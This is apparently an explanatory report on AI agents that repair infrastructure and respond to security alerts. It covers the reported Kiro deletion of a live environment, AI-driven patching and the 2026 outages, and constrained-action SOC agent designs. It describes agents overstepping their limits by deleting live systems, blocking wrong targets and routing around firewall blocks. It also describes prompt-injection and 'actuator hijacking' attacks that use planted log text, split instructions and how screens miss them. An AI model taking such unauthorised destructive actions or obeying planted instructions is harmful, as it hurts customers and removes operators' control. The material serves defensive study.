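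Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but published no figures. The useful comparison would be outages per thousand changes between agents and engineers doing similar work with similar permissions.

Some Amazon staff seem to have considered AI tools a distinct risk. After several outages of the company's shopping website in March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, citing the Financial Times, that a document prepared for an internal meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Tom's Hardware's *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues* quotes a statement in the same document that safeguards for generative AI tools "are not yet fully established".

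Amazon replied that only one of the March outages involved an AI tool and that none involved code written by AI. In that case, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon did not say whether this was the six-hour failure that, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, stopped millions of customers from checking out or using their accounts. The tool only gave advice, so limiting its permissions would not have prevented the mistake.

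If the newspaper's account of the deletion is accurate, Amazon is right that better access controls would have prevented the Cost Explorer outage, but the agent's involvement was more than a coincidence.

### Permissions inherited from an engineer

According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers running them and gave the tools the same permissions as those engineers. This is the simplest way to set up a coding agent, because the cloud accepts the agent's commands as if the engineer had typed them. Azure SRE Agent, by contrast, normally acts under its own managed identity.

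Engineers often have broad permissions because they may need them in an emergency, and employers trust them not to use those permissions carelessly at other times. An agent that inherits the permissions has all of them for every task, however small. It also inherits any mistakes in how they were set, so if the engineer at AWS had broader access than intended, Kiro did too.

Inherited permissions can also weaken rules that companies wrote for people. AWS normally required a second person to approve changes of this kind, but the newspaper's sources said the engineers in both incidents did not need such approval. An exempt engineer may still ask a colleague before doing something drastic, whereas an agent working under that engineer's permissions can act without consulting anyone.

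Amazon says it has since added "numerous safeguards", including mandatory peer review for access to live systems. The Decoder also mentions staff training, and argues that adding these measures only after the outage casts doubt on Amazon's claim that user error was to blame. This argument is weak because peer review is a sensible response to human error too.

What the peer has to review matters more, but Amazon does not explain it. If the peer approves only the engineer's access to the live system, an agent could still delete something afterwards. Requiring approval for each change would probably have stopped this deletion, because a reviewer can see that deleting a live environment is dangerous without repeating the agent's diagnosis. Most of the repairs that agents propose are much harder to judge.

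### Actions that are hard to undo

An action is reversible if a team can quickly restore the previous state without losing anything. For example, an engineer can unblock an address in seconds, or reinstall a release after rolling it back. Deleting the only copy of a database is irreversible. So is exposing a password to a stranger, although the team can limit the harm by changing the password.

Many actions fall between these. If templates describe the infrastructure, as in the AWS walkthrough, a team can delete a group of servers and build an identical one. But the templates don't contain customers' data or any settings changed by hand, and the service may be unavailable until the rebuild is complete. The deletion of Cost Explorer was reversible, but recovery took 13 hours. Grigorev also recovered his database, but he needed help from AWS support.

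A company therefore can't sort commands into safe and dangerous by name. Deleting a database that has an hourly backup loses at most an hour of data, while the same command on another system could destroy years of it. The company can make deletion less risky, for example by keeping deleted data for a week before erasing it, or by locking important resources so that only a person can unlock them for deletion. These measures work even if the agent makes a bad decision, as long as it can't remove the lock or erase the retained data itself.

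Deleting and recreating an environment is often the fastest way to repair a developer's test system. It clears every fault at once, including any that nobody has found, and no customers are using the system.

The rebuilt environment may work perfectly, but customers of a live system lose the service during the rebuild. An agent told to correct a fault, but not to keep the service available, could count the rebuild as a success. That decision is reasonable if only the fault is considered, but other factors make it harmful, such as who is using the system and how long a rebuild takes. A dry run could have helped by listing what Kiro was about to delete, provided that someone read the list.

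### How an agent patches a software flaw

Agents also patch software vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them. These agents have an advantage over those that repair outages because they can often test a patch with a single input.

Suppose a program sets aside enough memory for a name of 64 characters but never checks the length. A longer name overwrites whatever is stored next to it, which an attacker may be able to use to take control of the program. An agent would typically deal with the flaw in four steps:

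1. **Reproduce the fault.** The agent finds an input that triggers the flaw, such as a name of 70 characters that crashes the program.
2. **Write a patch.** It traces the crash to the missing check and edits the code to reject names longer than 64 characters.
3. **Rerun the input.** It rebuilds the program and enters the same name again. The program should now reject the name without crashing.
4. **Run the tests.** It runs the program's existing tests to check that everything else still works.

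Reproducing the fault first is important because, without an input that crashes the unpatched program, the agent cannot tell whether a successful run after the patch is due to the patch.

Even so, a bad patch can pass all four steps. A patch that rejected only names of exactly 70 characters would stop this crash, but a name of 71 characters would cause another. A careful system therefore tries many variations of the original input. A patch that rejected every name longer than 20 characters would remove the flaw but also lock out customers with longer names. Tests that use only names like "Alice" and "Bob" would not reveal this problem.

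DARPA, the American defence research agency, tested such systems in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, and seven finalists' systems had to find and patch them without human help. A patch had to remove the flaw and leave the program working. DARPA reported that the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 patches for such flaws. These totals combine the work of all seven systems, so a company using only one would have had worse results.

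By the autumn of 2026, AI was finding flaws on a much larger scale. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the leading models had found thousands of software vulnerabilities in the past few months. Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed a record of about 1,400 flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Neither figure separates patches written by agents from patches written by people, so they are evidence of the amount of patching needed, not of how well agents do it.

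Writing good patches still seems to be harder than finding flaws. Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is not quite as good at fixing bugs as at exploiting them (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). Nolan cites a study by the AI evaluation organisation METR, which found that human reviewers would have rejected half of the AI-written solutions that passed a prominent coding benchmark. The study covered programming in general, and the reviewers judged quality as well as correctness, so it doesn't show that half of all security patches are wrong. But it is a good reason not to approve a patch just because it passes its tests.

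### From a tested patch to a live system

Even a correct patch can cause an outage. The tests check one program, usually on a clean machine, but a company installs the patch on a live system where many programs depend on one another.

Another program may rely on behaviour that the patch changes. If a company's payroll software sends names padded with spaces to 80 characters, it will stop working when the patched program starts to reject them. The agent that wrote the patch may never have seen the payroll software. David Loker of CodeRabbit, which sells code review tools, told Nolan about a similar case in which an AI assistant wrote code that looked valid but rested on wrong assumptions about a company's systems. The code might have passed a quick review and would then have taken down the live database.

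Installing a patch often requires a restart, and a machine that has run for a year may fail to start again because of an old configuration error unrelated to the patch. Its work then has to move to other machines, which may not be able to handle it.

The person who approves the patch may know no more about these dependencies than the agent does. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, says this person "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches" (Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*). Human approval would be more useful if the request listed the programs that depend on the one being patched and included a plan for restoring the old version.

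The usual precaution is to install a patch on a few machines first, watch them, and then continue in stages. This limits the damage from faults that appear quickly, but some faults take much longer to show. Deutscher reports that one of the two bugs behind Microsoft's email outage in November 2026 had gone undetected for three months, while the other appeared a day before the outage.

### The outages of November 2026

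Several large American organisations suffered outages within a week in November 2026, and some commentators blamed hurried patching of flaws that AI had found. The evidence for that explanation varies greatly between outages.

| Outage | Explanation from the organisation | Connection to patching of AI-found flaws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft 365, 11–12 November | Software bugs, one of them in a network fix from the summer | None stated, and Microsoft has not said what the fix was for |
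| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), 13 November | Network instability, with a router under investigation | None |
| United Airlines, 16 November | Technical fault | None |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | Software bug in a hardware system | A senator's office blames patches, but the bank's statement does not |
| Apple, 17 November | Internal update | None stated |
| Marriott, 17 November | Technical fault | None |
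| National Security Agency (NSA), 17 November | Routine maintenance | The director of national intelligence blames patches |

The NSA outage has the clearest connection to the patching. It took down an internal network that the agency uses for classified information. *Jay Clayton addresses concerns amid widespread tech outages* (Price and Claman, 2026) describes an interview in which Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the installation of patches for PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Grantham-Philips and colleagues quote him as saying that some of the patched systems did "not come back up". AI had helped to find the flaws in PHP, and the NSA itself had urged organisations in October to fix them.

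CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several other sources who agree with Clayton. The NSA's statement described a temporary decline in performance during scheduled maintenance and did not mention PHP, according to EconoTimes' *Clayton Says U.S. Outages Show No Signs of a Coordinated Cyberattack* (2026). The two explanations are compatible, since installing patches is an ordinary part of maintenance. DiMolfetta's *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (2026) reports that the network appeared to be working again by 20 November.

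The evidence about the banks is weaker. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team told Forlini that botched patches were linked to both the "banking outages" and the NSA outage. Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase all had outages that week. Brian Moynihan, Bank of America's chief executive, later gave the same explanation for recent glitches at banks (Betz (2026), in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). Moynihan is in a good position to know about his own bank, which had 3,000 staff and 1,000 hired contractors patching flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos model. But JPMorgan blamed a software bug without saying whether a patch had introduced it.

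The Washington Sun, citing three unnamed sources, reported that bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that rushed fixes for AI-found flaws caused that week's outages. Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the* (2026) rates this claim misleading because it conflicts with the official explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA. The FAA's explanation is strong evidence against the claim, but the other two are weaker evidence because a bad patch could cause a "software bug" or trouble during maintenance.

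The FAA's failure did the most visible damage, causing about 12,000 cancellations and the longest nationwide halt to flights in 25 years. No evidence links it to security patches. A router problem flooded the network with data, and instability spread to 17 of the agency's 22 main air traffic control centres. Investigators were still looking for the root cause in mid-November. One of the two sites they were examining had a newly installed router, so a change may have caused this outage too, though not one made to fix a flaw that AI had found.

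None of these outages is evidence that an AI agent misbehaved. No official or company has said that an agent chose, wrote or installed the patches that failed, and Microsoft ruled out "AI / agents" as a cause of its outage. Some of the coverage refers to "AI-driven patches", which could be misread as patches that an AI wrote. In the cases that officials described, AI's known role was to find the flaws, which left people with far more patches to install in a hurry.

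More patches can mean more outages even if the quality of each patch stays the same. If one patch in 1,000 breaks something important, a company that installs 170 patches in a month has about a 16% chance of at least one such failure, and a company that installs 1,400 has about a 75% chance. The true failure rate is unknown, and no company needs every patch Microsoft releases, but the risk grows quickly with the number of patches installed. It grows further if staff have less time to test each one. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that the volume of fixes now leaves too little time to test every update fully.

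Companies can't avoid the problem by delaying patches, because attackers can use a published patch to find the flaw it fixes. Google's researchers have found that attackers now use language models to do this. As with marimo, the first attack may come within hours. A company that needs longer to test a patch can take the affected system off the public internet in the meantime, if customers can manage without it.

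Steinhauer compares patching to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but better than letting the bridge collapse. He hopes the number of patches will peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying problems in their software. Clayton told the public on 22 November to expect more disruptions as organisations update their systems (Parks (2026), in *Clayton says public should expect tech disruptions amid upgrades but remain ‘resilient’*).

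## Limiting a security agent to a fixed list of actions

According to the Financial Times, Kiro deleted a live environment because it had an engineer's full permissions and nobody had to approve its choice. An agent limited to a fixed list of actions can't delete an environment unless that action is on the list. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a security agent that works this way. Three of the four researchers work for Clone Systems, a security company in Cyprus.

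The agent can take only six actions: block an internet address, kill a process (stop a running program), quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user account, or run a script that the company has prepared. The model outputs an action and a target but never a command. Conventional software checks the target and builds the command.

### From a log line to a command

Suppose a stranger tries one password after another on a company's server over SSH, a common way to log in to a machine remotely. The server logs each failed attempt with the username and the address it came from. The table shows how the resulting alert moves through the system.

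| Step | What happens | What the design trusts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collection | A small program on the server sends the log entries to a central manager | The encrypted connection, but not the text, because the stranger chose the username |
| Correlation | The manager combines the entries into one incident, adds a severity score and redacts the log excerpt | The manager |
| Input screening | A language model looks for instructions planted in the incident | The screen's verdict |
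| Decision | The agent's model analyses the incident and proposes blocking the address | The model's choice of action and target, subject to later checks |
| Output screening | A language model looks for personal data and internal network details in the reply | The screen's verdict |
| Building the command | The manager checks the action and the address, then inserts the address into a ready-made command | The manager and its templates |
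| Execution | The program on the server runs the command | The finished command |

Before the command runs, software also checks that it uses a permitted program and contains no special characters. A command line treats some of these characters as the start of a second command, so without this check an attacker might hide a command inside a filename.

The design depends heavily on the manager, because someone who took it over could send commands to every connected machine. Koutidis and colleagues assume that no attacker controls the manager, but the flaws in Azure SRE Agent show that the software around a model can be the weak point.

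This particular alert hardly needs a language model. The design follows the pattern of Wazuh, an open-source security monitoring system, and a CISA guide gives a Wazuh configuration that blocks an address after eight failed SSH logins.

The closed list prevents a lot of harm. None of AIOpsDoom's three harmful repairs is on it, so a model that believed the false diagnosis still couldn't carry them out. The last entry is an exception, because its safety depends on the scripts the company adds.

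For the same reason, the agent can't roll back a faulty release or install a patch. Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that the list favours containment, and that other repairs would need a longer list or a person's approval. The design therefore suits a SOC better than an SRE team, whose repairs are much more varied.

### What screening catches and what it costs

The researchers used NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit for controlling a language model's inputs and outputs, for the two screens. The input screen has to let through a log that describes an attack but block one that contains orders to the agent. Blocked inputs never reach the agent's main model.

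They tested the input screen with 200 hostile inputs and 1,000 harmless log lines. They also tried two cheaper arrangements. One added a filter that used fixed patterns to undo common disguises, such as non-Latin letters that look like Latin ones. The other had a small model read everything first and pass only suspicious inputs to the full screen.

| Arrangement | Recall | False-positive rate | Average model calls per input | Median delay |
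| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model without screening | 25.0% | 0.0% | 1 | 0.31 seconds |
| Full screening | 94.5% | 0.1% | 3 | 14.14 seconds |
| Pattern filter, then full screening | 95.0% | 0.1% | 2.88 | 14.11 seconds |
| Small model first | 58.0% | 0.0% | 1.15 | 0.18 seconds |

The 25.0% comes from asking the unscreened model to classify each input itself. The full screen used the same model, so most of the improvement probably came from better instructions, such as one to watch for encoded text.

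An input that passes the full screen needs three calls in a row, one for each screen and one for the agent's main model. The pattern filter needs no model and caught all 50 disguised inputs when tested alone, although its designers built it to undo the four disguises used in those inputs. It also caught one input that the full screen missed. It barely changed the median delay because most inputs are harmless and still go through every step.

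The small model missed 84 of the 200 hostile inputs. It is also slower than its average of 1.15 calls suggests, because that figure is too low to include the main model's answer. When the researchers sent the small model's "harmless" verdicts to the full screen for confirmation, recall returned to 95.0%, but the average rose to 3.64 calls. They suggest combining the checks into one call and reusing verdicts for similar log entries, but have not tested either idea.

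Suppose an agent reads 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are hostile. At its measured rates, the full screen would block 94 or 95 of the hostile inputs and about 100 harmless ones, so about half of everything it blocked would be harmless. The false-positive rate comes from a single mistake in 1,000 lines, so the true number of harmless inputs blocked could be anywhere from about 3 to 560.

At 14 seconds each, a machine handling one input at a time would need about 16 days to process all 100,000, and about 12 hours to process the 3,000 daily alerts of a busy SOC. This kind of screening is therefore practical for alerts, but screening every log line would require much more computing power. Koutidis and colleagues consider the delay acceptable when a person will approve the action anyway, but too long for tasks such as deciding whether to let someone log in.

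The SOC also has to decide what happens to blocked alerts. If nobody reads them, an attacker could hide a real intrusion by adding an obvious instruction to the agent to the log, so that the screen blocks the alert. Blocked alerts should therefore go to an analyst, who would have to read the harmless ones too.

The researchers did not measure how well the output screen stops leaks. Its rules could also interfere with the agent's work, because they cover names and private network addresses, which the agent may need to mention when it recommends disabling an account or stopping a program on an internal machine.

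### Why 94.5% is probably too optimistic

All 200 hostile inputs came from three public collections of harmful requests, which researchers use to test whether chatbots refuse them. Koutidis and colleagues placed 150 of these requests inside realistic log entries and disguised the other 50. A request for help with a crime is much more conspicuous in a server log than a false diagnosis.

The screen did worst on the least blatant requests. It caught every input from two of the collections but only 80% of those from the third, where it classified ten moderately harmful requests as ambiguous. It might also miss a username that blames an outage on the web server's software, because such a username contains no harmful request.

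Tests with more realistic text gave much worse results, although they used different detectors. Two of the three detectors that Pasquini and colleagues tried missed every false diagnosis. Shah also tested an open-source detector from ProtectAI, which caught one of the 32 texts planted in cloud logs and wrongly flagged a harmless one. Nobody has run the NeMo screen on these texts, so its recall for false diagnoses is unknown.

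An attacker can also split an instruction across several log entries, each of which looks harmless alone. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this worked 76.4% of the time. The screen in the Cypriot design checks each request separately, and its designers did not test it on split instructions. A screen that kept recent entries from the same machine might catch some of them, but it would have more text to process each time.

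Karanjai and colleagues tested a combination of input filtering, stricter instructions to the model and output checks. The combination reduced successful attacks by 90.4%, but 8.4% of attacks still succeeded. At that rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 58% chance of succeeding at least once. Screening can reduce the number of attacks that reach the agent, but the limits on its actions still have to work against those that get through.

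### Permitted actions against the wrong target

Koutidis and colleagues tested those limits by simulating three attacks on a machine connected to their system. The attacks produced 54 alerts, and the agent proposed 41 actions in response.

| Simulated attack | Alerts | Actions proposed | Quality of the response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing passwords over SSH | 26 | 36 address blocks | Right action, right target |
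| Running a program that gives the attacker remote control | 14 | 1 process to kill | Right action, wrong target |
| Misusing a valid account | 14 | 4 address blocks | Attacker's address, but the account stayed active |

The system was in manual mode, so every action needed a person's approval and none ran. The system proposed an action 19 to 58 seconds after an alert.

The researchers conclude that the closed list and the argument check limited the effects of both kinds of mistake. This is only partly convincing. The check would have rejected the wrong process only because the agent had copied a value in the wrong format from the alert. If the agent had copied the process ID of another running program, the format would have been correct and the check would have accepted it.

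Limiting the damage from the agent's mistakes did not stop the attacks. The remote-control program would have kept running. The intruder with the valid account could have returned from another address because the agent never disabled the account, although that action was on the list.

Barnes (2026) found in *OpenSec* that agents with a short list of actions often choose the wrong target. The agents could isolate a machine, block a domain or reset a user's account. Barnes tested four models on 40 simulated incidents each, in which an attacker moved from a phishing email towards stealing data. The evidence included planted instructions.

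| Model | Incidents in which it acted | Incidents with a wrong action | Share of incidents with a wrong action, when it acted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% |

Barnes concludes that the models lack restraint, because they all identified the real threat when they acted but also hit innocent targets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 waited longest and had the fewest incidents with a wrong action. However, the last column, calculated from Barnes's figures, suggests that this was mainly because it acted less often. When it did act, it was about as likely as DeepSeek 3.2 to make at least one mistake.

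Only 38% to 54% of the models' containment actions came after they had gathered trusted evidence about the target. The models date from 2025, and their instructions listed every containment tool with examples, which may have made them more likely to use those tools. But better models would not remove the weakness in the design, because checking only an argument's format doesn't show whether the target machine belongs to an attacker or a customer.

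### Actuator hijacking and the source of each target

An attacker can exploit this weakness. Xuan Dong Nguyen uses the term "actuator hijacking" for an attack in which text in a log causes a SOC's agent to use its privileges to take a harmful action. The attacker only needs to be able to trigger a log entry on a monitored machine, and doesn't need access to the SOC.

Nguyen tested eight scenarios on a deployed security system in which a model's decisions controlled the firewall. Three succeeded without the defence. In one, the agent blocked the network's own gateway, the device that connects the network to others. A fixed list of actions would have allowed this, because blocking addresses is a normal response and the gateway has a valid address.

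Nguyen's defence checks where each target came from. Trusted software first extracts particular fields from the log and labels each with its origin. The agent may act only on a target from one of those fields, never one taken from free text. In the SSH example, the address would have to come from the server's own record of the connection. A stranger could still write a customer's address in the username field, but the agent could not block it on that basis.

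None of the eight scenarios succeeded against the full defence. The test covered one model on one system, and with so few scenarios the difference between three successes and none could be due to chance. The better argument for the defence is that it does not require the model to recognise an attack.

In *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC*, Addington tested an agent using GPT-4 on 15 invented cases with planted instructions or with logs that falsely implicated the company's own machines. The agent took a harmful or incorrect action 22% of the time. Checking only the format of its proposals reduced this to 18%. Addington's system, Agent-Lock, also checked the origin of the evidence and the importance of the target, and no harmful actions got through. The share of real threats that the agent handled correctly fell slightly, from 98% to 94%.

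In a separate test, 8 of 10 planted instructions succeeded when Addington turned off the origin check, and none succeeded with it on. These results are hard to reconcile with the 22%, because eight successes would be more than half of the 15 cases, yet the agent with no checks failed in fewer than a quarter. The tests consistently indicate that format checks are inadequate, but the sizes of the effects are unreliable.

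Agent-Lock's checks on proposed actions took 54 milliseconds on average, compared with 14 seconds for the full NeMo arrangement. Looking up an address in a table is much faster than having a language model judge a paragraph, so a company can check every action this way without long delays.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies the same idea to the whole action. The agent may use a log from a failed software build to decide which file to examine, but not to choose the tool, mark a change as approved or trigger a second attempt. Each of those decisions needs its own trusted source. In 400 coding tasks, no unauthorised value or action got past the checks, but the agent safely completed only 231.

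A target from a trusted source can also be wrong. The attacker may be guessing passwords from a customer's hacked computer, or from an address that hundreds of people in an office share. The server would record that address correctly, but blocking it would lock out legitimate users. Some web servers also log an address supplied in the visitor's request, and software that treated this field as trusted would let the attacker choose the target again.

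### Protected assets, rate limits and expiry

A company can limit the harm from a wrong target by listing assets that the agent may never touch. Agent-Lock sorts machines into tiers and won't isolate or shut down any in the top tier, such as the servers that handle staff logins. It treats any machine missing from the company's inventory as top-tier. Addington proves that a planted log entry can't cause the agent to disrupt a top-tier machine. The proof holds regardless of the model's judgement, but it assumes that the inventory is correct and that the commands have no unexpected side effects.

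Ordinary security products already have such lists. Wazuh's *Blocking attacks with Active Response* explains how to list addresses that the software should never block, which would have protected Nguyen's gateway. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* describes similar exclusions for users, devices and addresses, but advises against using them because they weaken protection against serious attacks. If an intruder takes over an excluded machine, the software will not contain it automatically. Having a person review proposed actions against these assets would be safer than ruling them out.

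Protected lists don't help customers much, because a public website can't list the address of everyone who might legitimately visit it, and home internet addresses often change.

Rate limits limit the damage when an agent repeats the same kind of mistake. The Cypriot system limits the number of actions in each round and makes the agent wait before it repeats a response to the same alert rule and target. The waiting period would not stop the agent from blocking a hundred different customers, but the overall limit would slow it down. Agent-Lock calls a person if the agent takes more than three medium-risk actions within 60 seconds. Addington's experiments did not test this rule, and an attacker might exploit it by triggering several harmless responses first, so that the response to the real attack has to wait for a person.

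Automatic expiry works well for blocked addresses. Wazuh's guide uses a 30-minute block, and another Wazuh example uses 700 seconds. When a block expires, an innocent customer regains access without complaining, but so does a real attacker. Wazuh's *active-response* therefore allows longer blocks for repeat offenders. If an attacker can frame the same customer several times, this setting would lengthen the customer's block each time.

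An expiry time doesn't help with an action that a timer can't reverse, such as deleting a file. The table gives suggested limits for each action on the Cypriot list.

| Action | Possible harm from a wrong target | Suitable limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Block an address | Customers lose access | Protected list and automatic expiry |
| Kill a process | A live service stops | Approval on machines that customers depend on |
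| Quarantine a file | An application fails until someone restores the file | Protected list for system files |
| Delete a file | Permanent loss if there is no backup | Approval every time, or quarantine instead |
| Disable an account | An employee can't work | Approval for administrators' accounts |
| Run a prepared script | Depends on the script | Separate rules for each script |

### Approval according to risk

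Companies differ on how much to automate. Microsoft recommends letting its Defender security software remediate threats automatically on all device groups. Its *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* also describes a middle setting in which some actions are automatic and others wait for approval. Shah proposes a stricter division for agents that debug cloud systems. The agent could read data freely but would need approval to make changes, and software would block shell commands and changes to access permissions altogether.

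The division should depend on the target as well as the action. Killing a process on an employee's laptop may lose a few minutes' work, while killing one on a payment server could stop sales. Agent-Lock uses the company's inventory and its calendar of planned maintenance to tell such cases apart, so errors or gaps in those records can lead to bad decisions.

Requiring approval only for risky actions also gives reviewers fewer requests, which may help them take each one seriously. It does not solve the over-reliance seen in Microsoft's phishing trial, so each request should show where the target came from.

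Delayed approval adds another risk, because operating systems reuse process numbers. If the reviewer takes an hour to approve killing process 4172, that number may belong to another program by then. The software should check the target again just before it runs the command.

These limits apply only when the agent proposes an action, but an attacker may want it to propose nothing. Pandey and Bhujang restricted GPT-4o mini to three prepared recommendations, one of which was no action. When planted text was written as if by someone in authority, the model still recommended no action for 20% of real attacks. Marking the log fields as untrusted, without restricting the answers, had reduced this to 11%, so the fixed choices gave no extra protection against that trick. A SOC that automates its responses should apply the same evidence checks to a decision to do nothing as to a decision to block an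 address.

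## Official guidance on deploying agents and stopping rogue ones

Government agencies published two documents in 2026, neither binding on companies, about how much authority to give an agent and what to do when it misuses that authority. *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, from May, covers how to deploy agents safely. A set of ten practices from October covers incidents in which an agent does something nobody told it to do.

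The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote the May guidance with CISA and the NSA in the United States and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The five countries form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the 30-page document is the alliance's first cybersecurity guidance specifically on AI agents.

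### Five categories of risk

The agencies sort the risks of agents into five categories and illustrate most of these with office work, such as approving purchases. The table gives an infrastructure example for each category, but only the behaviour example comes from the agencies.

| Category | How the risk arises | Infrastructure example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its task needs, or someone steals its identity | An agent that only has to restart web servers can also delete the database |
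| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure, for instance because software checks permissions only once | An engineer withdraws an agent's access to the firewall, but the agent keeps changing rules because the software checked its permissions at start-up |
| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in a harmful way, or someone manipulates it | An agent told to maximise uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
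| Structure | Errors spread between connected agents and tools | One agent invents the cause of an outage, and a second agent carries out a repair based on it |
| Accountability | Nobody can reconstruct why an action happened or who is responsible for it | Three agents contribute to a wrong firewall change, and their separate logs don't show which one made the mistake |

The categories overlap. In another of the agencies' examples, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install patches. A malicious insider asks it to install a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. The agencies file this under behaviour, but the permissions contributed at least as much, since an agent that installs patches doesn't need to delete firewall logs. Without that permission, the insider's request would have failed however it was worded. The agencies recommend keeping agents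 away from systems where they could write to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

### Recommendations for deploying agents

The agencies' most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. Taken literally, this would rule out most of the remediation agents that companies already run on live systems. But the agencies also explain how to control high-impact actions, so they evidently expect some organisations to go further. Their conclusion, which is easier to follow, is to start with clearly defined low-risk tasks and extend the agent's authority in stages as evaluations justify it. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, because eliminating the task may be safer.

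Each agent should have its own identity, as Azure SRE Agent does with its managed identity, and should receive short-lived credentials for privileged actions. Software should check the agent's permissions on every request, and the agent should not be able to change them.

The people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise them to classify actions by likely impact and how easily they can be reversed. Resetting a system or deleting critical records would need approval. If the agent is uncertain, it should stop and ask a person. This is sensible for most repairs, but an intruder can continue an attack while the agent waits.

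The agencies recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Approval by several agents is weak protection if they share a model, because they may all make the same mistake, as the agents tested by Tsegai and colleagues sometimes did. A check by conventional software, such as looking up whether an address belongs to a customer, is less likely to repeat an agent's mistake.

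The agencies also want companies to be able to roll an agent back to an earlier version that behaved well. This does not undo changes the agent has already made, so companies need a separate way to restore their infrastructure.

The agencies make dozens of further recommendations but do not rank them by cost or benefit. They list filters for planted instructions alongside least privilege, although such filters caught few of AIOpsDoom's false diagnoses. The agencies do acknowledge that controls on an agent's input only partly reduce the risk. A small team that can't do everything would get more protection from restricting permissions first.

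### What counts as a rogue agent

The May guidance advises companies to prepare and test a plan for a compromised agent but gives little detail on what the plan should contain. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, is more useful. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, writes technical standards for the US government. "Super intelligence", or SI, is now the government's preferred term for AI, and the document's definition of an "SI agent" covers ordinary agents like those companies use for repairs.

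The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and these compromise the explicit or implicit limits its operator set on the task, or the measures that keep people in control. The definition does not require hostile intent, although headlines such as *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) call these agents "rogue". An agent that breaks its limits while trying to fix a website would qualify.

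A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become such an incident. If an agent without authority over the firewall prepared a change to it and a permission check stopped the change, the company should still investigate.

The agencies treat actions caused by prompt injection as instructed, because an attacker gave the instruction. The attacks by Pasquini and Tenet would therefore be primarily cybersecurity incidents, not control incidents. Kiro's reported deletion of a live environment might count as a control incident, depending on whether its operators had at least an implicit rule against it.

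This distinction helps analyse incidents afterwards but is little help in the first few minutes. An engineer who sees an agent opening ports on a firewall can't tell whether it misread genuine telemetry, acted on a planted log entry or is controlled by someone who stole its credentials, but has to stop it in all three cases.

### The ten practices

The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and say they "may also apply" to those that deploy them. Some practices, such as watching for attempts to copy the model itself, have little relevance to a company that rents an agent. Most still apply, as the last column shows.

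| Stage | Practices | Application to a remediation agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prepare | Technical controls; readiness of staff | Restrict permissions and network access, build a way to stop the agent, and rehearse using it |
| Detect | Monitoring for unexpected activity; checking and securing the monitors | Compare live settings with approved ones, using software the agent can't alter |
| Respond | Collecting and analysing evidence; mitigation and shutdown | Save the agent's records and end its access |
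| Recover | Verifying and strengthening containment before restarting | Fix the cause, then restart with less authority |
| Report | Coordinating with affected parties; notifying government; informing the public | Tell customers, suppliers and the authorities what happened |

The agencies' most specific advice is about preparation. An organisation should let an agent contact only listed network addresses where possible, and should route that traffic through a gateway it monitors. It should decide in advance how to score an incident's severity and which events will trigger an automatic response. It also needs a way for outsiders to report that its agent is affecting them.

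Official guidance tells organisations to expect that agents will often find and exploit configuration errors. If a company blocks an agent from the firewall's control panel but lets it edit the templates that set the same rules, the agent may get around the block without intending to evade it. The company therefore has to look for every route by which the agent could change the firewall.

The list puts evidence collection before shutdown, and *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) summarises the response stage in the same order. A team that followed this order literally would gather logs while the agent was still changing rules. But the agencies intend organisations to consult all ten practices throughout an incident, so the numbering need not be a sequence of steps.

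### A remediation agent that rewrites firewall rules

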